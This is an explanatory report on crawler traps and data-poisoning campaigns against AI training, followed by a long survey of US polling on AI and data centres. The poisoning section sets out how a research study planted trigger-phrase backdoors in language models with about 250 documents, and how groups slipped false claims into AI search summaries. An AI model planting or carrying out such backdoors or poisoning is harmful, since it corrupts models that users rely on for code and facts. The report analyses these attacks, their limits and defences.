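404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* explains why robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away, may not work. Companies use many different crawlers and often change the crawlers' names, and some ignore the file or find ways around it. OSnews, a technology news site, expressed the resulting grievance by asking, "If corporations don't respect us, why should we respect them?"

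Crawlers also cost website owners money. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler visited the website of iFixit, a repair company, more than a million times in a day, or about 12 times a second. OpenAI's crawler visited another website more than 3 million times in a day, although that site consisted of billions of linked pages and so was almost a crawler trap.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, counted more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers in March 2025 (*Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth*, 2025). Although that was just under 1% of all the requests it handled, a sudden burst of crawler requests can still overwhelm a small site.

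Publishers let search engines copy their pages and got readers in return. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* describes rapid declines in these referrals while AI companies crawled on an unprecedented scale, almost always without paying.

### Mazes, decoys and blocks

Some website owners try to trap crawlers. Nepenthes, a free program by a pseudonymous coder called Aaron B, generates pages of random links that lead only to more such pages. The pages load slowly on purpose, so a crawler that cannot recognise the trap wastes time. Aaron B told 404 Media that the program was partly an expression of rage at how the internet was changing, and labelled it "deliberately malicious".

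Someone who claimed to run an AI company said crawlers could easily avoid such a trap. Aaron B replied that the server's logs showed several million visits, including some by Google. The logs are good evidence that crawlers entered the maze, but they don't show whether anyone trained a model on its contents.

*Miasma*, by the programmer austin-weeks, combines a maze with poison. By default, the poison comes from Poison Fountain, an unaffiliated project, but site owners can choose another source. According to Miasma's documentation, owners should use robots.txt to warn crawlers away, so that only those that ignore the warning are trapped. The documentation also states that Miasma's developer has no control over what Poison Fountain sends, so owners who use Miasma are probably publishing material they have never checked.

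Cloudflare's opt-in AI Labyrinth is gentler. When Cloudflare detects a crawler ignoring a site owner's wishes, it leads the crawler through hidden links to AI-written pages. Cloudflare did not want to add to misinformation, so the pages contain real scientific facts, though unrelated to the site. The links also help Cloudflare identify crawlers, since hardly any person would follow four in a row.

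Cloudflare also began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for new sites have allowed search crawlers but blocked training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Free accounts moved to the same settings unless their owners opted out.

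The new default also blocks crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI unless site owners can refuse the AI use. Owners who fear losing search traffic can keep their old settings, as Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* explains.

Blocking is usually better for an owner worried about server costs, because a maze has to keep sending pages to the crawler. But a block alerts the operator that the crawler has been detected. Cloudflare built the Labyrinth partly because operators responded to blocks by changing their methods.

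### The 250-document experiment

Poison Fountain draws on research showing that small amounts of poisoned data can be effective, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The best-known example is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how the amount of poisoned data needed changes as models grow.

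The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and ran each combination three times.

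Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers tested this on 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and measured the output's perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 indicated a noticeable decline in the quality of the text.

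With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents, at about 1,680 tokens each, made up a small share of the training text, as the table shows.

| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
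| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data. If the largest model had needed the same share as the smallest, an attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents. An earlier experiment used 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of this length.

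### Why the number stayed nearly constant

The most likely explanation is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on another billion clean documents does little to change what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which helps offset the extra clean text.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that poisoned examples have to appear in a certain number of separate training steps for the attack to work.

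The pattern also held when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The backdoors were easier to remove than to notice. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English weakened the backdoor considerably, and similar training almost eliminated it from the smaller model. AI companies give their models much more corrective training than this, but they cannot assume that it will always work, because earlier research found that some backdoors remained after such training, especially in large models.

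### What 250 documents cannot do

News coverage often turned this result into a claim that 250 documents can ruin an AI model. Freiberger wrote in *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* that the documents "can crash billion-parameter AI models". Three Monash University academics claimed in an article republished by Stuff (2026) that the documents could compromise the outputs of models "of any size".

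The study does not support either claim. The poisoned models wrote normally unless the trigger appeared. The researchers intended this, because a hidden backdoor is more dangerous than an obvious fault. On eight standard tests, a model with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean version. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

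Poison Fountain's faulty code, as its founders describe it, has no trigger and is instead meant to make a model worse at programming in general. Its effect would therefore be diluted by all the correct code in the training data. If a model were trained on a million correct versions of a common piece of code and 250 faulty ones, and reproduced them in proportion, it would make the mistake about once in 4,000 attempts. In practice it would probably do so less often, because models tend to favour the most likely continuation.

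An obscure subject is easier to poison because there is less accurate text to outweigh. AIhub (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a dataset's tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on it became more likely to spread harmful errors, even without a trigger phrase. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much text as in the 250 documents. The result is a good reason to worry about models' medical advice, but it doesn't show that so little poison would make a model worse at writing code.

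Filters make general damage even harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a company trains a model on 1 trillion tokens of code and that 1% of it must be faulty to cause noticeable harm (the true threshold is unknown). About 6 million poisoned documents would then have to survive filtering, compared with 250 for a backdoor.

| Share of poison the filter removes | Documents needed for a backdoor | Documents needed for 1% of the code |
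|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 6 million |
| 90% | 2,500 | 60 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 600 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 6 billion |

Producing that much text would not be difficult. The campaign's supporters hope to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, so an hour's supply could make up 1% of the imaginary company's code. Getting crawlers to collect the poison and companies to keep it is harder.

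The fountain is public, so an AI company can download as many examples as it likes and train a filter to recognise them. Anthropic makes a related point, calling poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the company can then inspect its data and the finished model.

Subtle bugs are harder to filter than gibberish, but companies can run code to see whether it works. They also improve their models through reinforcement learning, setting programming problems and rewarding solutions that pass tests. A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, argued that many recent gains came from this training, which poisoned web pages do not affect. Such training would probably correct many of the mistakes a model had learned from faulty code, but not those the tests miss.

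### Has anyone measured an effect?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model. Even for data poisoning in general, the security company Vectra AI found no figure for how often it happens in any of the surveys or analysts' reports it checked for its guide *Data poisoning*. Bad training data would change what a model writes rather than its speed, which counts against Freiberger's suggestion that sabotage may explain why ChatGPT feels slower.

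Data poisoning has succeeded against some AI search tools. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups once got a false report of Donald Trump's death from rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. One Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, reports that Google's AI Overviews in February featured Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a Cantonese-speaking cat in a top hat.

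Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who tried something similar. The journalist published a made-up ranking of reporters by hot-dog-eating skill, with their own name at the top. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Training takes far longer than that, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a live web search. An AI company can fix that kind of error by ignoring the page, without retraining the model.

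Planted text can also reach collections that companies use for training. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported finding propaganda from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use. Poison Fountain's code could presumably get into the archive the same way, but developers' filtering might then remove it.

United Nations University suggests that crawler traps could degrade training data and perhaps cause "model collapse", in which models get worse by learning from machine-made text. That is possible in principle, but a company that noticed the problem could exclude the affected sites. Like Nightshade, the traps could still be useful if they made scraping more expensive.

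### Protest, sabotage and harm to bystanders

The idea of poisoning data as a protest is older than ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers for the public to use its data as a bargaining chip. People could go on a "data strike" by withholding their data, or contribute meaningless or harmful data. One existing tool, AdNauseam, clicked on every advertisement a user saw so that Google could not tell what interested them.

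The Monash academics argue that data poisoning can be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. They compare it with sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls, and cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system. But Rawls meant public lawbreaking by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain's founders are anonymous and their links are hidden, so "sabotage" describes the campaign better than "civil disobedience".

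Consent is a better argument for the site owners. Thomson, who teaches visual communication, sees poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. An owner who has asked companies not to crawl a site doesn't owe them accurate information, and a company that crawls it anyway has little right to complain about what it collects.

The people who use the company's model have more right to complain than the company does, because they took nothing from the owner. The Monash academics accept that users trust AI too much, and that poisoning could therefore add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* also warns of collateral damage. Subtle bugs are particularly harmful because a programmer would notice gibberish at once but might put a plausible mistake into a hospital's software. They are also harder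 for filters to catch.

Poisoning might also harm the wrong developers. The largest AI companies can afford to test their data thoroughly, while a university that trains a small model on Common Crawl may have to use more of its data unchecked. A successful campaign could therefore give the largest companies an advantage.

Poison Fountain's founders could argue that reducing a threat to humanity justifies some faulty software, and this would be a serious argument if the poison slowed the development of dangerous AI. If it only made models less reliable, the faulty software would harm people without making them safer, and a powerful AI that makes unpredictable mistakes is not obviously safer than one that works.

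Wilkowski doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of low-quality AI content known as slop. The doubt about slop seems right for many crawler traps, because they add more machine-made text to a web already full of it.

### Computer-misuse law

The Monash academics say the legal position of individuals who poison data is unclear. They think US or UK computer-misuse laws might apply, and that interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. The European Union's AI Act mainly puts the responsibility on AI companies, by requiring measures to prevent and detect poisoning.

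In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage someone's computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting code or information. Damage includes impairing the integrity of a program or data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair how a computer works. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned model is an impaired program, and Poison Fountain's statement that it wants to "inflict damage" would help prove intent.

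A site owner would have a reasonable defence, because they put files on their own server, and the company's crawler took them and the company decided to train on them. The prosecutor would also have to show that one site's pages damaged a particular model, which is hard when nobody has measured any such damage. The defence is stronger for an owner who told crawlers to stay out, and much weaker for someone who plants false information on a site they don't own, such as Wikipedia.

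Miasma's documentation says website owners are responsible for obeying the law and their hosting company's rules, and that the project is not liable if a crawler's operator retaliates. Owners who only block crawlers take much less legal risk, because they send nothing that could do damage.

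## What opinion polls show

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023, before most of the organised opposition existed, and overall worry has barely changed since. Their opinion of data centres changed later and much faster. In August 2025 voters were evenly split over having one nearby, and a year later three-quarters opposed it.

### Worry about AI since 2021

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US research organisation. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

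| Survey | All adults | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The jump came between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer, so the data-centre and school campaigns of 2025 and 2026 cannot have caused it, though they may have drawn support from it. Pew's question also does not distinguish mildly worried people from committed campaigners, so worried people could have become far more active without changing the result.

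According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question differed slightly by describing AI as programs that learn human tasks. The surveys before and after the jump used identical wording. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the two-point rise since 2025 could be due to chance.

The total has stayed steady, but since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The figures for individual age groups are less certain than the total, but the fall among 50- to 64-year-olds continued through three surveys in a row.

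In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that works with the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Young adults and jobs

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. The share who answered "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Responses to Pew's question did not show this temporary improvement. The two series agree about young adults. Among those under 30, the share who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

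More people now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought it would reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew asks about the next 20 years, and its figure rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In both surveys, the increase was larger among adults under 30, at 12 or 13 points.

Fear for their careers probably explains some of young adults' growing worry about AI, but it can't fully explain the age trends. People aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses (from 69% to 72% in Pew's surveys), yet their overall concern about AI fell. The share of young adults who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20% in a year, and 41% said they had no trust at all.

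### Seven in ten against a local data centre

Gallup first asked about data centres in March 2026, in telephone interviews with 1,000 adults. It asked whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Of all respondents, 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 7% were strongly in favour (Gallup, 2026). In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* notes that opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

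Heatmap has the clearest trend because it has asked the same question four times. The share of respondents who opposed a data centre near their home rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The latest poll surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. More than six in ten were strongly opposed.

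Other pollsters found the same trend. Navigator, a progressive polling project, published its latest figures in September 2026 in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026). The table also draws on Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

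| Pollster | Opposed, earliest survey | Opposed, latest survey | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 26%, March 2025 | 65%, April 2026 | 39 |
| Heatmap | 42%, August 2025 | 75%, August 2026 | 33 |
| Navigator | 32%, December 2025 | 58%, September 2026 | 26 |
| Emerson College | 42%, December 2025 | 63%, 2026 | 21 |
| Annenberg | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | 12 |

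Polls of local opposition to data centres differ by far more than sampling error would explain. In December 2025 alone, pollsters put it at 32%, 42% and 52%. Much of the difference comes from the answers respondents could choose. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 30% did so in early 2026. Gallup offered no such option that March. If Annenberg's neutral respondents had split the same way as the rest, opposition would have been 70%, almost exactly Gallup's figure. Following one pollster over time is therefore safer than comparing two.

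The Annenberg survey shows the smallest rise in the table, but it is the best evidence that individuals changed their minds, because 1,241 of its respondents answered both rounds. Opposition among them rose by 12.5 points, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Bad for society, good for me

In October 2026 ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effects. The sample came from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, and the margin of error was two points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. Asked about AI's effect on themselves, 50% called it good and 49% bad. More people called AI extremely bad for society (17%) than extremely good (2%).

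The contrast is smaller than it sounds. The "bad" answers differ by only eight points, so most people may have answered both questions the same way. Since 57% called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for themselves, at least 7% must have said both. The true share could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the totals alone. People also tend to rate their own situation above the country's on subjects unrelated to AI, such as schools and crime.

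The poll's questions on risks and benefits suggest why the two answers might differ:

| Effect of AI's growth | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| High risk that AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| High risk that many jobs disappear | 65% |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 54% |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% |
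| Big chance of easier everyday tasks | 34% |
| Big chance of more productive people | 20% |
| Big chance of many new jobs | 13% |

The benefit people most often expected is one users notice personally, whereas most of the risks affect everyone. About as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance of easier everyday tasks, but the two answers are not really comparable, because someone might call a 5% risk of extinction high but probably wouldn't call a 5% chance of easier tasks big.

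### Using AI while disliking it

In Navigator's polls, more Americans say they use AI, but fewer view it favourably. Half of respondents used AI tools at least once a week in December 2025, according to *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), and 55% did by September 2026. Over the same period, favourable views of AI fell from 49% to 42% and unfavourable views rose from 41% to 51%. In Annenberg's surveys, however, the share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in early 2026 to 21% in the summer.

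People who use AI less tend to be more critical of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and several other characteristics. This doesn't prove that using AI makes people view it more favourably, since optimists may be more willing to try it. Young adults are an exception to the pattern, because they use AI more than any other age group but are among its harshest critics.

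People can also benefit from a tool while disliking its wider effects. A graduate who refuses to use a chatbot for job applications won't stop employers from replacing junior staff with AI, and may lose out to applicants who do use one. Annenberg's figures fit this explanation well. Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about AI's effect on education, but the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about jobs (57% and 58% expected a negative effect) and privacy (69% and 68%).

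Annenberg asked how often people "use or interact with" AI, which would include barely voluntary uses, such as seeing a summary above some search results or using a tool that an employer requires. People may still find such tools useful. Half of American workers say AI has saved them time at work, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026).

High use is evidence that people find AI products helpful, but not good evidence that they are happy with how companies build or sell them. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, close to the 71% of non-users who said so.

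### Nearby or anywhere in the country

People object more to a data centre the closer it would be to them. Change Research has asked registered voters about three distances, with these percentages opposed:

| Date | Anywhere in the US | In the local area | Near their own home |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| December 2025 | 42% | 52% | 64% |
| April 2026 | 53% | 65% | 73–74% |

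Supporters of data centres often blame this pattern on nimbyism (from "not in my back yard"), which means accepting something in principle but wanting it built elsewhere. Nimbyism may explain the differences between the columns, but it doesn't explain the growth in opposition, because opposition to data centres anywhere in the country rose by 39 points, at least as much as opposition to nearby ones.

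A poll by Blue Rose Research for the climate campaign group Climate Power measured nimbyism more directly. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 52% would not support data centres near where people live, and only 8% had no general objection but would not support one in their own community. By October, ABC News found 66% against new data centres in the country and 72% against one in their community, a difference of only six points. These results make it less surprising that, as Bove reported, so few opponents live near a data centre.

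### How much people care

Few Americans consider AI a leading political issue. In Navigator's September poll, 16% named it as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December. Inflation and the cost of living came first at 60%, followed by jobs and the economy at 44% and health care at 38%. November's exit poll gave a much higher figure, 56%, because its question was directly about AI and data centres. Navigator's figure better reflects what people think about unprompted, though it probably misses voters who see data centres as part of the cost of living.

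Many people also knew little about data centres. In January 2026, a quarter of the 8,512 adults Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed had heard nothing about them, and only a quarter had heard a lot. Views were more negative by September, but many people were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them (Kennedy, 2026).

Recently formed opinions can depend on what a pollster offers people. In Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), likely voters favoured a ban on data centres near them by 52% to 33%, but switched to allowing data centres when the question added conditions on electricity rates, property taxes and other benefits. The switch is encouraging for developers, but voters in a poll can assume, as residents at a town meeting cannot, that the developer will keep its promises.

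### Differences by party and age

Majorities of both parties oppose local data centres, which is unusual for a national issue in the United States, but Democrats are more opposed than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 81% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 58% of Republicans opposed one in their community. That 23-point gap between the parties is wider than the 16-point gap on whether AI is bad for society, which 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans say it is.

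Some Republicans still support data centres. Among those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 53% wanted more of them in the country. In Texas, where the governor had just frozen grid connections, Republicans supported local construction by 45% to 43% in August, while 75% of Democrats opposed it, according to the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas. Nationally, however, Republican opposition rose from 39% to 54% in about four months in Annenberg's surveys, slightly more than it did among Democrats.

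Young adults are the most opposed to data centres. In the ABC poll, 80% of those under 30 opposed a local one, compared with 69% of those aged 65 or over. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) reports that 67% of voters under 35 blame data centres "a lot" for electricity prices, compared with 44% of those over 65.

Which age group is most negative about AI itself depends on the question. People over 65 are the most likely to feel more concerned than excited, but adults under 30 are the most likely to call AI bad for society. Navigator found that people under 55 viewed AI more favourably than older people did, perhaps because it grouped adults in their twenties with those in their thirties and forties. The gap between men and women under 55 was larger than the gap between the two age groups, with 58% of these men and 36% of these women viewing AI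 favourably.

### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the US in early 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in Italy, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited than most.

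The polling firm Public First asked people in 15 countries whether they supported building more data centres. Only 26% of Americans did, the lowest share of any country polled, compared with about a third of people in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, TechInformed reported. Public First's slide deck *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". That seems too strong given the support figures, which were only slightly higher in western Europe. Low support can also mean that people have no opinion yet, which is more likely in countries with fewer large projects.

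### Schools and the arts

More Americans expect AI to harm education than to help it, though they are less negative about its effect on education than on most other areas. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% expected a positive effect on education and skills over ten years and 40% a negative one. Adults under 30, many of whom had recently left school or college, were more negative (51%) than those aged 65 or over (29%).

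Neither number measures support for a moratorium like New York City's, because a parent could think AI will harm education and still want children to learn about it. In a DHM Research poll of Oregon voters, 58% supported teaching children about AI, and two-thirds supported a temporary block on new AI data centres, according to VanderHart (2026). Schools can teach students about AI while banning its use, as New York's rules for high schools partly show.

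In an Annenberg survey early in 2026, 43% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the creative arts and 22% expected a positive one. Among adults under 30, the figures were 53% and 14%. This suggests some sympathy for artists, but it doesn't show whether respondents think companies should need artists' consent to train AI on their work. The Glaze researchers' survey covered consent, but nearly all its respondents were artists.

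### Is it the bills, the companies or AI?

As in the Fox News poll of July 2026, few opponents of data centres mentioned AI when Gallup asked them in April to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, about a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI. When Navigator gave people a list to choose from, energy use and utility costs came first at 44%, ahead of water at 38%.

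Heatmap found that the share of voters who blamed new data centres "a lot" for rising electricity prices grew from 28% in August 2025 to more than half in May 2026. The answers were fairly similar across regions, although the evidence that data centres have raised bills is much stronger in the PJM region than elsewhere. Many people were therefore probably reacting to national news as well as to their own bills. Worry about energy was also less closely linked to opposition than worry about the environment was. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people who worried about the affordability and availability of energy opposed a local data centre, compared with 65% of those who did not. For worry about the environment, the figures were 78% and 52%.

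Analysts have drawn different conclusions from the polls. The researcher Andy Masley reviewed them and concluded that the backlash against data centres was not simply about AI or large technology companies, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). Public First found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres, and called attitudes to AI "critical". But this is only a correlation, and anger about a local data centre might lead someone to dislike AI.

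In November 2025, Americans apparently did not object to data centres more than to other large buildings. A survey of 1,000 people commissioned by the Salata Institute at Harvard scored support for local projects from 0 to 1, and data centres got 0.51, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57). But in a 2026 poll by Public First and ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, data centres were the least popular of ten kinds of development. Support was 20 points lower than opposition, whereas power plants and other electrical infrastructure had slightly more supporters than opponents. Power plants can be noisy and dirty too, so nuisance alone does not explain the difference. Another reason may be that data centres compete with their neighbours for the electricity that power plants supply.

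Annenberg's repeated interviews suggest that growing hostility to AI did not drive the recent rise in opposition to local data centres. That opposition rose by 12 points, while the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Opposition was also nearly as common among heavy users of AI (60%) as among non-users (64%). Existing distrust of AI could still have contributed if people who already disliked it learned only in 2026 what data centres were for.

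Change Research came closest to testing this directly. In April 2026 it used two versions of its question, one that mentioned AI and one that described data centres only as places that store and process data. Nationally, 55% were opposed when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it did not. Opposition to data centres nearby was almost the same with either wording. Either AI matters little to most opponents, or so many people already connect data centres with AI that mentioning it makes little difference. The same test would have been more informative in 2024, when fewer people had heard of data centres.

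A University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 adults included a randomised experiment comparing kinds of investment companies could offer in return for public support. The experiment can show what might change people's minds, but not what they disliked in the first place. To separate people's motives, researchers could describe the same data centre to everyone and randomly vary what it is for (AI or hospital records), who owns it (a large technology company or a local one) and whether neighbours' bills are guaranteed not to rise. If the guarantee removed most of the opposition, the dispute would be mainly about money. If people still refused the AI data centre but accepted the one for hospital records, the dispute would be much harder to settle with a better tariff.
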